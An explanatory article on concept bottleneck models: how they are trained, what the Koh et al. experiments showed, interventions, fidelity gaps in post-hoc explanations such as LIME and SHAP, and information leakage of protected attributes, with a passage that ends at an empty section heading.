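# Concept bottleneck models: how the choice of concepts shapes the fairness of explanations

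## How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions in two steps. Given a knee X-ray, for example, it first estimates properties that radiologists have names for, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space, and then computes the severity of the arthritis from those estimates alone. Anyone who wants to know why the model graded a knee as severe can read the estimates and see exactly what the final step used, which most neural networks don't allow. Researchers recommend CBMs particularly for medicine, where a patient may depend on the reasons as much as on the answer. This raises the question of whether a model with exact explanations can still be unfair, by giving some people worse explanations than others.

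Each named property is a *concept*, and the full list that a model may use is its *concept set*. To learn a concept, the model needs training examples for which a person or another model has recorded the concept's value, called the *concept label*. Human choices therefore affect both the list and the labels, and either can serve some groups better than others. A *protected attribute* defines these groups. It is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that should not lead to worse treatment for anyone.

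The more common approach is a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the model has been trained, for example by estimating how much each input feature affected the output. Such an explanation can be fluent and still misdescribe the model, in which case it lacks *faithfulness*. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's own reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how well the explanation persuades a reader. An explanation can be faithful even when the model is wrong.

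*Explanation fairness* is a further demand: explanations should be equally accurate and usable across groups, and people alike in the relevant respects should get like reasons. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, put the part about like reasons into a formula. Write $E$ for the explanation that a person receives, $R$ for the features that are relevant to the task, and $A$ for the protected attribute. With the sign $\perp$ for statistical independence, their requirement comes to

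$$E \perp A \mid R.$$

Under this formula, group membership should make no difference to which explanations people get once the relevant features are fixed. Popoola and Sheppard illustrate this with two hypothetical loan applicants who differ only in their group. Both get the loan, so a check on outcomes reveals no problem, yet the model penalises one of them more for debt and credits the other more for income. However, a model that gave everybody the same useless explanation would satisfy the formula, so explanation fairness must involve more than this. Popoola and Sheppard hold that equal attributions are necessary but not sufficient for people in all groups to understand and act on what they are told.

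### The two predictors, with an example

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and its usual notation. An input $x$, such as the pixels of an image, goes into the *concept predictor* $g$, which returns one number for each of $k$ concepts. Those numbers go into the *label predictor* $f$, which returns the final answer:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x)).$$

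The concept predictor is typically a large neural network that people can't interpret, while the label predictor is small, often just a weighted sum. People can therefore inspect how the model gets from the concepts to a label, but not how it gets from the input to the concepts. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, calls this selective interpretability. It also states the underlying assumption that, given the concepts, the input holds no further information about the label ($y \perp x \mid c$). This assumption fails if the concept set lacks something the task needs.

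A small case with invented numbers makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose a label predictor for knees uses three concepts, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present), and computes severity on a scale from 0 to 3:

$$\hat{y} = 0.2 + 1.0 \times \text{narrowing} + 1.2 \times \text{bone spur} + 0.6 \times \text{sclerosis}.$$

Sclerosis is a hardening of the bone beside the joint. For one patient, the concept predictor returns 0.5 for narrowing, 0.1 for a bone spur and 0.5 for sclerosis. The score is $0.2 + 0.5 + 0.12 + 0.3 = 1.12$, which rounds to grade 1. The explanation is this sum, in which narrowing contributed 0.5, sclerosis 0.3 and the bone spur only 0.12.

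A radiologist looks at the same X-ray and sees an obvious spur. She sets that concept to 1, leaves the others alone, and the score becomes $0.2 + 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 2.2$, or grade 2. Replacing a predicted concept value by hand and recomputing the answer is called an *intervention*. It needs no retraining, and with a linear label predictor she could have calculated the change in score beforehand by multiplying the weight by the size of the correction, $1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.08$.

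The explanation before her correction was faithful to the model's computation, in which the spur did contribute 0.12, but it was wrong about the knee. Without her correction, the patient would have received too low a grade and a wrong reason for it. If the concept predictor misses spurs more often in the X-rays of one group, members of that group will get wrong reasons more often, even though each reason accurately describes what the model computed.

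The label predictor applies the same weights to everyone, so two patients with the same concept values get the same contributions and the same grade. The loan applicants' predicament therefore cannot occur in this model. Any differences in the reasons people receive must come from the concept values, which depend on the concept predictor, the labels used to train it, and the choice of concepts. However, the shared weights may not suit every group equally well, because training fits them to the whole population. If a bone spur indicates less about severity in one group than in another, the shared weight will be wrong for at least one of them.

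### Three ways to train it

Each training example consists of an input $x^{(i)}$, its concept labels $c^{(i)}$ and the correct answer $y^{(i)}$. The loss $L_Y$ measures how far a predicted answer is from the correct one, and $L_{C_j}$ does the same for concept $j$. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses to train the model.

Independent training fits the two predictors separately, both on the recorded labels:

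$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}); y^{(i)}\big).$$

The label predictor thus learns from true concept values, although in use it will receive predicted ones. Sequential training removes the mismatch. It fits $\hat{g}$ in the same way, freezes it, and then trains the label predictor on its output:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big).$$

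Joint training fits both at once, on a weighted total:

$$\hat{f},\hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes a wrong concept relative to a wrong answer. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept predictor can output whatever numbers most improve the answer, and the model becomes an ordinary neural network with a narrow middle layer. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, concept accuracy takes precedence and the result approaches sequential training. An intermediate value lets the developer decide how far the predicted concepts may depart from what their names describe in order to improve the answers.

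*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) gives the usual assessment of the three training schemes. Joint training often produces the most accurate answers but the least trustworthy concepts. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to reduce accuracy. Sequential training is a compromise between the two. The choice of scheme determines how much a reader can rely on a concept such as "bone spur: 0.7" in an explanation.

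### The founding study

The idea predates the term "concept bottleneck model". In 2009, Lampert and colleagues used named attributes to identify animals, and Kumar and colleagues used them to recognise faces. Neural networks that go straight from pixels to answer later overtook such systems in accuracy. Koh and colleagues asked whether predicting concepts first still had to make a model less accurate.

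For their medical task, Koh and colleagues used knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The data comprised 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, each covering one knee at one visit. The model had to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard severity scale from 0 to 4. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades because the recorded concepts could hardly distinguish them, which left a scale from 0 to 3. After filtering out rare findings, they had ten concepts: bone spurs and sclerosis at four sites each, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. Radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so the concepts nearly defined the answer, which is true of few tasks.

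The other task was to identify a bird's species, out of 200, from a photograph. The dataset has 11,788 photographs, and the model used 112 yes-or-no concepts about features such as wing colour and beak shape. A majority vote within each species gave all its photographs the same concept labels. The table compares the errors with those of a standard model, which has the same architecture but ignores the concepts in training.

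| Model | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard model | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Koh and colleagues describe the performance of concept bottleneck models as comparable to that of standard models. If anything, this understates the knee results, where the sequential and joint models beat the standard model, and the sequential model matched it with about a quarter of the training data. But it overstates the bird results, where the independent and sequential models made over a third more mistakes than the standard model. The joint model came closer, but only with $\lambda$ set to 0.01, compared with 1 for knees. The usual view that independent training does worse than sequential training also fits the knee results better, since independent training did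 no worse on birds.

All these figures, including the concept errors, are averages over a whole test set. The concept errors were low (about 3% for the birds), and lower than when concepts were read out of a standard model after training. But the average error can be low even when one concept is usually wrong for a particular group of patients.

A piece of theory in the same study suggests when the detour pays. Take a linear problem with normally distributed inputs, where the concepts depend on the input and the answer depends on the concepts, each with some noise. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of the independent CBM's excess error to the standard model's is at most

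$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $k$ the number of concepts, and $r$ the noise variance of the concepts divided by that of the answer. With one concept per hundred input dimensions and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answer, the bound is $0.11/1.1$, so the CBM has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, the bound rises to about a half. Few, clean concepts are what help, and the derivation takes for granted that they suffice for the answer.

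Concepts can also make a model less vulnerable to misleading context. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, matching each species to one type of background in training and shuffling the matches for the test. The standard model misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint CBM. They attribute this to many species sharing a concept such as black wings, so the concept predictor is trained on that concept against many backgrounds and is less likely to rely on any one of them. They did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to bring the same benefit.

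### Correcting the concepts

To measure how much interventions help, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert with a program that replaced predicted concept values with the recorded ones, step by step. In the knee task, it corrected one concept at a time, in an order they had chosen beforehand using separate data. Correcting just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model had the lowest error of the three, as expected, because its label predictor had learned from true values. In the bird task, the program corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and picked these groups in random order, so many corrections probably had no bearing on the bird in question. Accuracy rose little until the program had corrected several groups.

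In one jointly trained knee model, the error went up slightly when the program supplied the true concept values. The model had been trained with $\lambda$ at 0.01, which put very little weight on concept accuracy. The label predictor had adapted to the concept predictor's own version of each concept, so the true values were on the wrong scale. A user would have no warning of this, because the screen would still show "bone spur" even though entering the correct value pushes the answer away from the truth.

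Good accuracy does not guarantee that interventions will work well. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network they used as label predictor with a single linear layer, accuracy before any intervention hardly changed, but interventions helped less, and the researchers could not explain why.

An intervention changes a value inside the model, so its effect is not evidence about causes in the body. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might predict arthritis well without causing it. Correcting a wrong value for swelling would still make the predicted grade more accurate. A patient who reads "severe, because of swelling" has learned why the model gave that grade, but not what caused the arthritis.

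Unlike the simulated expert, real users sometimes overlook things. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people, who sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent or told two species of sparrow apart. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change those concepts. About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did (36% with emails, 35% with birds).

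Participants who intervened mostly did so in the right places. In the bird experiment, participants changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. They classified 88% of the birds correctly when they had changed something and 79% when they had not. In the email experiment, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more open to interpretation, changing concept values brought no gain. Across all participants, the option to correct concepts gave no significant advantage in either experiment over seeing only the model's answer. An advantage appeared for birds (86% against 79%) only after Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never used the option, and they acknowledge that the remaining participants may simply have been more motivated. Interventions are therefore an uncertain remedy for unequal concept errors, because they depend on someone looking at the concepts and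 being able to check them.

In a standard CBM, even a successful correction leaves the other concepts unchanged, because the model treats the concepts as independent of one another given the image. When the radiologist confirmed the bone spur, the value for sclerosis did not change, however often the two occur together. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, addresses this by having the model learn typical combinations of concepts. Each correction then raises the weight of the combinations that agree with it, which changes the values of the remaining concepts. On the bird photographs, this version reached 72.4% accuracy before any correction, compared with 67.5% for a standard CBM in the same set-up.

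### Variants in use in 2026

More than 80% of the papers that Knab and colleagues reviewed deal with images only. In most recent CBMs, unlike in the knee model, a language model or a vision-language model supplies the concepts. The image features tend to come from CLIP, a pretrained network that matches pictures with text. Continuous concept values and linear label predictors are the norm, but no training scheme dominates. Park calls a model *soft* if it passes on continuous values and *hard* if it passes on only whether each concept is present or absent. Hard models discard information and are often less accurate.

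*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) divides these models into top-down and bottom-up. A top-down model starts from a list of concepts that an expert or a language model wrote before training. A bottom-up model starts from the images. A separate method finds recurring visual patterns, which are named afterwards. This approach leaves out concepts that cannot be seen, such as abstract relations.

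The label-free CBM is the best-known top-down kind. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) extend it in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* and follow its method closely. They ask GPT-4 for the most important features for recognising each class and for the things commonly seen around it. They drop phrases that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or rarely active in the images, and then train the concept layers to reproduce CLIP's matches between images and phrases, so nobody has to label concepts by hand. The *post-hoc CBM* takes an already trained image network, finds directions in it that correspond to concepts, and trains a new label predictor on those. Despite its name, it is not a post-hoc explanation in the sense above.

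Other variants loosen the bottleneck, because a strict one can discard information needed for the answer. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a whole vector to capture shades of meaning, and hybrids that add an unnamed channel alongside the concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built such a hybrid at the size of a working language model. Their Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and over 33,000 named concepts, and it comes within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concept set was too long for a panel of experts to draw up, so an automated pipeline distilled it from millions of documents. A trained annotator then labelled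 more than a trillion tokens of text with those concepts.

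## Why its explanations are more faithful than post-hoc ones

Anyone who has a CBM's concept values and its label predictor can repeat the final step exactly, because the answer depends on nothing else. With a linear label predictor, this means redoing a sum like the one in the knee example. Write $\hat{c}_j$ for the predicted value of concept $j$, $w_j$ for its weight, and $b$ for the constant that the model adds for everybody. The score is

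$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \hat{c}_j,$$

and the contribution of concept $j$ is the product $w_j \hat{c}_j$. Together with the constant, the contributions add up to the score with no approximation error, because they are the very numbers that the model added.

This exactness requires the displayed values to be the ones the label predictor receives, and the label predictor to be linear. In the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, the label predictor receives raw scores rather than probabilities between 0 and 1, so multiplying a displayed probability of 0.9 for "black wing" by its weight would give the wrong contribution. For knees, Koh and colleagues mostly used a small three-layer neural network, in which the effect of a bone spur can depend on how narrow the joint space is, so there is no single list of contributions. Recomputing the prediction remains exact, so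 a radiologist can set the narrowing to zero and see whether the model would still have graded the knee as severe.

### Explaining a finished model from outside

Post-hoc methods have to estimate what a CBM can simply display. LIME, one of the most widely used, builds a simple substitute for the model around a single case. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, describe the steps. LIME makes altered copies of the case (1,000 in their experiments), runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original. It then fits a linear model to the weighted results and reports that model's weights as the explanation. With $B$ for the finished model, $E$ for the substitute and $\pi_x$ for the weighting around the case $x$, LIME looks for

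$$\arg\min_{E} \; D(B, E, \pi_x) + \Omega(E),$$

where $D$ measures how far the two disagree and $\Omega$ penalises complicated substitutes. The explanation describes the substitute, and is right about the model only as far as the two agree.

SHAP, the other standard method, reveals the input features one at a time and credits each with the change in the output when its value becomes known, averaged over all possible orders. SHAP values also add up to the model's output, so this property is not enough to make an explanation faithful. The contributions in a linear CBM are more faithful because they are intermediate results of the calculation that produced the decision, while a SHAP value is an average over many hypothetical inputs, some of them unlike any real person's record.

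Concept probes come closer to what a CBM offers because they explain a trained network using named concepts. TCAV (Kim et al., 2018) finds a direction in the network's activations that separates examples of a concept, such as stripes, from other images. It then measures how the output changes along that direction. This works only if the network has learned the concept.

Koh and colleagues tested that condition by fitting linear probes to their standard models, which were trained without concept labels. On knees, the best probe predicted the concepts with a root mean square error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the concept bottleneck models. The correlation with the true values was 0.72 for the probe and 0.84 for the bottleneck models. On birds, the probe got 9% of the concept values wrong, and the bottleneck models got 3% wrong. A probe on a "self-explaining" network, which learns features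 without named concepts, did no better on knees than one on the standard model.

The bottleneck models had an obvious advantage here because their training included the concepts, and a more flexible probe might have recovered more from the standard models. But as Koh and colleagues point out, even a perfect probe would show only that the network contains information about the joint space, not that it used that information to predict the grade. Testing that would require changing the network's value for the joint space and nothing else, which is an ordinary intervention in a CBM but which nobody knows how to do cleanly with a probe.

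### How a post-hoc explanation can hide discrimination

LIME and SHAP work from outside the model, which anyone who controls the model can exploit. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) wrapped a biased classifier in what they call scaffolding. It uses a detector to distinguish real people's records from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP generate, which tend to look different. The scaffolding sends real records to the biased classifier and altered copies to a harmless one, so LIME and SHAP end up explaining the harmless one. On several datasets, including the COMPAS records of criminal defendants in the United States, extremely racist classifiers went on discriminating while their explanations looked innocuous. The attack has prompted work on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025).

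A company can also deceive people without changing its model. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term *fairwashing* for rationalising an unfair model's decisions, and showed that a dishonest company could search for a set of simple rules that makes those decisions look fair.

The scaffolding trick does not work on a linear label predictor. The explanation uses the same weights and concept values as the decision about that person, so there are no altered copies of the person's data to detect. Discrimination could still enter through the concept values, for instance by information leakage, when they carry more information than the concepts' names indicate. But an inspector would know that anything affecting the answer had passed through those values.

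### The fidelity gap

A post-hoc explanation can also conceal discrimination when everybody is honest. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove a simple identity about this. Call the difference between two groups' average predictions the parity gap, and write $\varepsilon = E(x) - B(x)$ for the explanation's error on one person. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

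$$\text{parity gap of } E - \text{parity gap of } B = \bar{\varepsilon}_1 - \bar{\varepsilon}_0.$$

Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women. If the explanation reproduces the men's rate but puts the women's at 50%, anyone who judges the model by its explanations will see a gap of 10 points instead of 20. An explanation that was wrong by the same amount and in the same direction for both groups would show the true gap, even if the error were large.

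The *fidelity gap* measures how unequal the errors are. Let $M$ score the agreement between model and explanation, for instance 1 if both give the same yes-or-no answer and 0 if they don't. The fidelity for group $j$, with $N_j$ members, is the group's average score:

$$F_j = \frac{1}{N_j} \sum_{i \in j} M\big(B(x_i), E(x_i)\big).$$

Balagopalan and colleagues use two versions of the gap. One is the shortfall of the worst-served group from the overall fidelity $F$, and the other is the average difference between pairs of the $G$ groups:

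$$\Delta = \max_j \,(F - F_j), \qquad \Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)} \sum_{k<j} |F_k - F_j|.$$

They measured both on four datasets, with a logistic regression and a neural network as the models to explain. The table gives their results for LIME in percentage points of agreement.

| Outcome (groups) | Logistic regression, shortfall of worst group | Neural network, shortfall of worst group | Neural network, gap between groups |
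|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (sex) | 0.8 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam (race, five groups) | 2.0 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending (race, two groups) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Balagopalan and colleagues summarise their findings as gaps in fidelity of up to 7% between subgroups, and fidelity up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. The 21% comes from the bar-exam data. The 7% fits the LIME results on another measure, AUROC, which compares how the model and the explanation rank people. The largest gap on that measure was 6.6 points. On plain agreement, the gap between men and women in the income data was about three times as large.

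The group with the least faithful explanations can be the majority. In the income data, the gap between the sexes was 20.6 points, and the worse-served sex fell 6.9 points below the average. Both figures can be true only if that sex makes up about two-thirds of the people, which in this dataset means the men. With logistic regression, the gaps were small throughout, possibly because LIME's substitute model is also linear.

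SHAP had no gap when it could use every feature, because its values add up to the model's output for everyone. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted it to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations readable. They also retrained LIME's substitutes with more weight on the cases the substitutes got wrong. This reduced the neural network's gaps on three of the four datasets, though gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Training decision trees on equal numbers from each group did little to reduce the gaps on most datasets.

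The effect of such gaps on decisions is less certain. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations, and found that wider fidelity gaps made the officer's decisions more unequal in accuracy between male and female applicants. They estimate that, with 60,000 applicants a year, unequal explanations alone would cause over 200 wrong decisions. But they based the officer's behaviour on experiments with a different task, and they acknowledge that only studies with real users could confirm the effect.

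*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes how less faithful explanations for one group could harm that group. In its example, a diagnostic model relies on an irrelevant feature such as the hospital's name. The explanations for men show this, so doctors distrust the model and use their own judgement. The explanations for women wrongly list fever and heart rate as the reasons, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women.

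Dai and colleagues compared six explanation methods on three datasets, using several measures of quality. They found significant differences between groups in 30 of 162 combinations (18.5%). Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold, so the problem seems real but far from constant. One measure adds noise to every feature outside an explanation's top five. If the explanation has picked the right features, the prediction should hardly change. On this measure, groups differed significantly in 11 of 36 tests, seven of them with neural networks. SHAP was among the methods with the most disparities, although it had scored a perfect zero in the other study. An explanation's values can add up correctly and still highlight the wrong features, and this can happen more often for one group.

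Mhasawade and colleagues looked for the causes of LIME's gaps in simulated data, where they could change one condition at a time. A shortage of training examples from one group produced small gaps, of at most 1.6 points. When a feature related to the outcome very differently in each group, the gap for a neural network reached 27.6 points. In real income data, gaps between the sexes were about 5 to 8 points even with equal numbers of men and women in training. Balancing the data may therefore leave much of the problem in place.

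For the label predictor of a CBM, the fidelity gap is zero by construction. Let the explanation $E$ be the full sum of contributions. Then for every person

$$E(x) = b + \sum_j w_j \hat{c}_j = f(g(x)) = B(x).$$

Agreement is perfect in each case, so $F_j = 1$ for every group and both versions of the gap are zero. This can be established without an audit and remains true if the population shifts, but only when the explanation includes the whole sum. If a screen shows only the five largest of 112 contributions, omitting the rest introduces an approximation error, which may well be larger for some groups than for others. A *side channel*, a path from the input to the answer that bypasses the concepts, would also affect the answer without appearing in the sum.

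The conditions that gave LIME its widest gaps still cause problems in a CBM. If a concept relates to the outcome differently in different groups, the shared weight cannot fit all of them. The error is then in the predicted grade, and the explanation accurately reflects how the model reached that grade.

### Whether the concepts come from the right part of the image

The guarantee of faithfulness covers only the step from the concepts to the answer, not the concept predictor. A patient who asks why the model reported a bone spur must still rely on post-hoc methods, with their weaknesses.

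Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied such methods to the bird models, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that seem to have influenced an output most. No map for "leg colour" highlighted the leg, and the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. This happened with both joint and independent training, and on photographs for which the model had predicted the concept correctly. They concluded that the concepts corresponded to nothing meaningful in the image, but they also suspected that saliency maps might be unsuited to the task. The evidence is awkward because it uses a post-hoc explanation to show that a model is less interpretable than it seems.

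Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, got around this by covering parts of the image and measuring the effect. Let $x^{-j}$ be the image with the part that belongs to concept $j$ blacked out, and $x^{-j'}$ the image with some unrelated part blacked out. They averaged two quantities over concepts and images:

$$|g_j(x^{-j}) - g_j(x)| \quad \text{and} \quad |g_j(x^{-j'}) - g_j(x)|.$$

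If the concept predictor uses the right part of the image, covering that part should have a large effect on its prediction, and covering something else should have almost none. For the birds, the two effects were 0.113 and 0.107, so covering a bird's tail changed the predicted tail colour barely more than covering something else. In one example the prediction stayed the same with the tail hidden, apparently because the model inferred the colour from the head and body. A label-free CBM did no better, at 0.053 and 0.052. The difference was larger in photographs of everyday objects, at 0.144 and 0.095.

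Black patches make images unnatural, but filling the gaps with an average colour gave similar results. A better objection is that inferring a tail from a head is sensible if the two always go together. Raman and colleagues accept that such a predictor can be accurate, but they object that "tail colour" in the explanation then no longer refers to the tail.

The training data seem to be largely responsible. Raman and colleagues also built images of squares and triangles in which the shape in one position gave no clue to the others. Covering the relevant shape now changed the concept value by 0.500, while covering an irrelevant one changed it by only 0.052. Even then, they could shift the concept values of their deepest models by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 by searching for the most damaging changes outside the relevant region, although those models had perfect accuracy on ordinary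 images.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) defend CBMs in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*. They trained CBMs to classify poker hands from pictures of three playing cards, with each card as a concept. When the cards appeared in many combinations, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the correct card. They then gave each type of hand a fixed set of cards, so that the two, three and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together and the model had no way to learn which was which. Most of the saliency maps then failed to pick out the correct card, except for a few cards such as the four of clubs, which occurred in more than one type of hand. Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in both conditions, so it could not be used to detect the difference.

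The bird data resemble the fixed hands, because every photograph of a species carries the same concept labels. The bird results may therefore reflect that dataset more than CBMs in general. The success with varied hands also makes it less likely that saliency maps are useless here, though Furby and colleagues used a different kind of map. Each knee X-ray has its own labels, which should help. But findings such as spurs and sclerosis often occur together, and a predictor that infers one from the other will be wrong about patients who have only one. Such patients may be more common in one group than in another.

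### Concept predictors trained on other data

Post-hoc CBMs, which build on an already trained image network, carry a further risk because concept labels for the task's own images rarely exist. Developers instead train the concept predictor on a different image dataset or use another model to generate the labels. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) examines both practices and counts label-free CBMs as post-hoc CBMs.

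They began by replacing the concepts with random combinations of the network's activations, which mean nothing. With enough of these, classification was almost as accurate as with real concepts. A simplified case shows why. Suppose the activations $a$ vary in only $m$ independent directions, so that $a = Uz$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and $m$ numbers $z$. Let the meaningless "concepts" be $c = \sigma(Pa)$, with a random matrix $P$ and an invertible function $\sigma$. If there are at least $m$ of them, then

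$$a = U(PU)^{+}\sigma^{-1}(c),$$

where $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that need not be square. A label predictor that is flexible enough can recover the original activations in this way and classify as if there were no bottleneck. High accuracy is thus no evidence that the concepts mean anything.

To check the concepts directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They compared the model's learned label predictor, which maps concepts to classes, with the correct rule, under which a "red striped square" must be red, striped and square.

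| Training of the concept predictor | Concepts right on the task's images | Classes right, learned label predictor | Classes right, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Very different images, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random errors in the labels | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

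The concept predictor in the second row was 98% accurate on its own training data. When it was transferred to the task, its values no longer matched their names, but the label predictor learned to compensate and still predicted every class correctly. A user would see a perfect classifier whose contributions added up exactly, even though the number beside "striped" often did not measure stripes.

Random labelling errors did little damage because, unlike errors that followed a pattern in the images, they cancelled out in training. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, rarely recognised these concepts. Its concept predictor scored 85%, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image. The 4% figure probably exaggerates the problem in practice, since Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs and these images were geometric shapes on white. To check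 for problems with training images from a different source without needing concept labels from the task, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two collections of images apart. The more easily it could do so, the worse the concept predictor did when moved from one collection to the other (correlation above 0.9).

### Faithful to the model and true of the person

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept predictor faithful if its values match the true concepts. A CBM meets a weaker standard, because it guarantees only that its explanations match what the model computed. It can still get a concept wrong, as it did when it missed the bone spur in the knee example. The model may also be right about the knee for a poor reason, such as by inferring a narrow joint space from a bone spur.

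An audit of fidelity gaps cannot detect wrong concept values. Suppose a model gets 95% of the concept values right for one group and 80% for another. Its explanations match its computation perfectly in both groups, so the fidelity gap is zero, but members of the second group receive false statements about their bodies at four times the rate. An auditor can find this disparity only by comparing the predicted concepts with the true ones separately for each group.

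## How information beyond the concepts reaches the answer

A concept predictor can get every concept right and still pass on information that the concepts' names don't describe. Most CBMs send continuous values to the label predictor. Suppose the value for a bone spur is 0.62 for one patient and 0.58 for another. Both mean that a spur is probably present, and a screen that rounds to one decimal shows 0.6 for both. But if the small difference depends on something other than the spur, the label predictor can learn to use that extra information, which is called *information leakage*.

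The extra information can be a protected attribute. In an invented example, half the patients are women, and half of each sex have a spur. The doctors who graded the training X-rays put women half a grade lower than men with the same findings. The bone spur is the only concept, and the trained concept predictor gives these values:

| Patient | Spur | Predicted value | Recorded grade |
|---|---|---|---|
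| Man | no | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| Woman | no | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| Man | yes | 0.58 | 2.0 |
| Woman | yes | 0.62 | 1.5 |

If values above 0.5 count as "present", the model predicts the concept correctly for every patient, so comparing predicted and true concepts by group reveals no disparity. A label predictor that knew only whether there was a spur could at best predict 0.75 or 1.75, which would be off by a quarter of a grade for every patient. A small neural network that receives the predicted values can match all four grades exactly, which reproduces the doctors' bias. The explanation would show "bone spur: 0.6" for both a man and a woman with a spur, but the woman would get the lower grade.

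A weighted sum can't do this with one concept, because a weight large enough to turn 0.04 into half a grade would make the spur itself add more than twelve grades. It can do this with many concepts, without any single value or weight looking odd. If fifty concepts each come out 0.04 lower for women and each has a weight of 0.25, the difference is $50 \times 0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, or half a grade.

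### Two kinds of leakage

The formal definitions use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Write $C_i$ for the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ for its predicted value and $Y$ for the correct answer. *Task leakage* occurs when

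$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y),$$

so that the predicted concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. *Inter-concept leakage* occurs when a predicted concept reveals more about another concept than the true one does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j).$$

Only the excess counts. Spurs and sclerosis often occur together, so even a perfect value for one says something about the other.

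In the example, knowing whether there is a spur narrows four equally likely grades to two, which provides one bit of information. The predicted value provides two bits because it identifies the grade exactly. The extra bit is the patient's sex. Neither definition mentions protected attributes, so this bit counts as task leakage only because sex helps to predict the recorded grades. Replacing $Y$ with sex tests for it directly. The true spur value carries no information about sex, while the predicted value carries one bit. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) uses a related test for gender.

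### The early demonstrations

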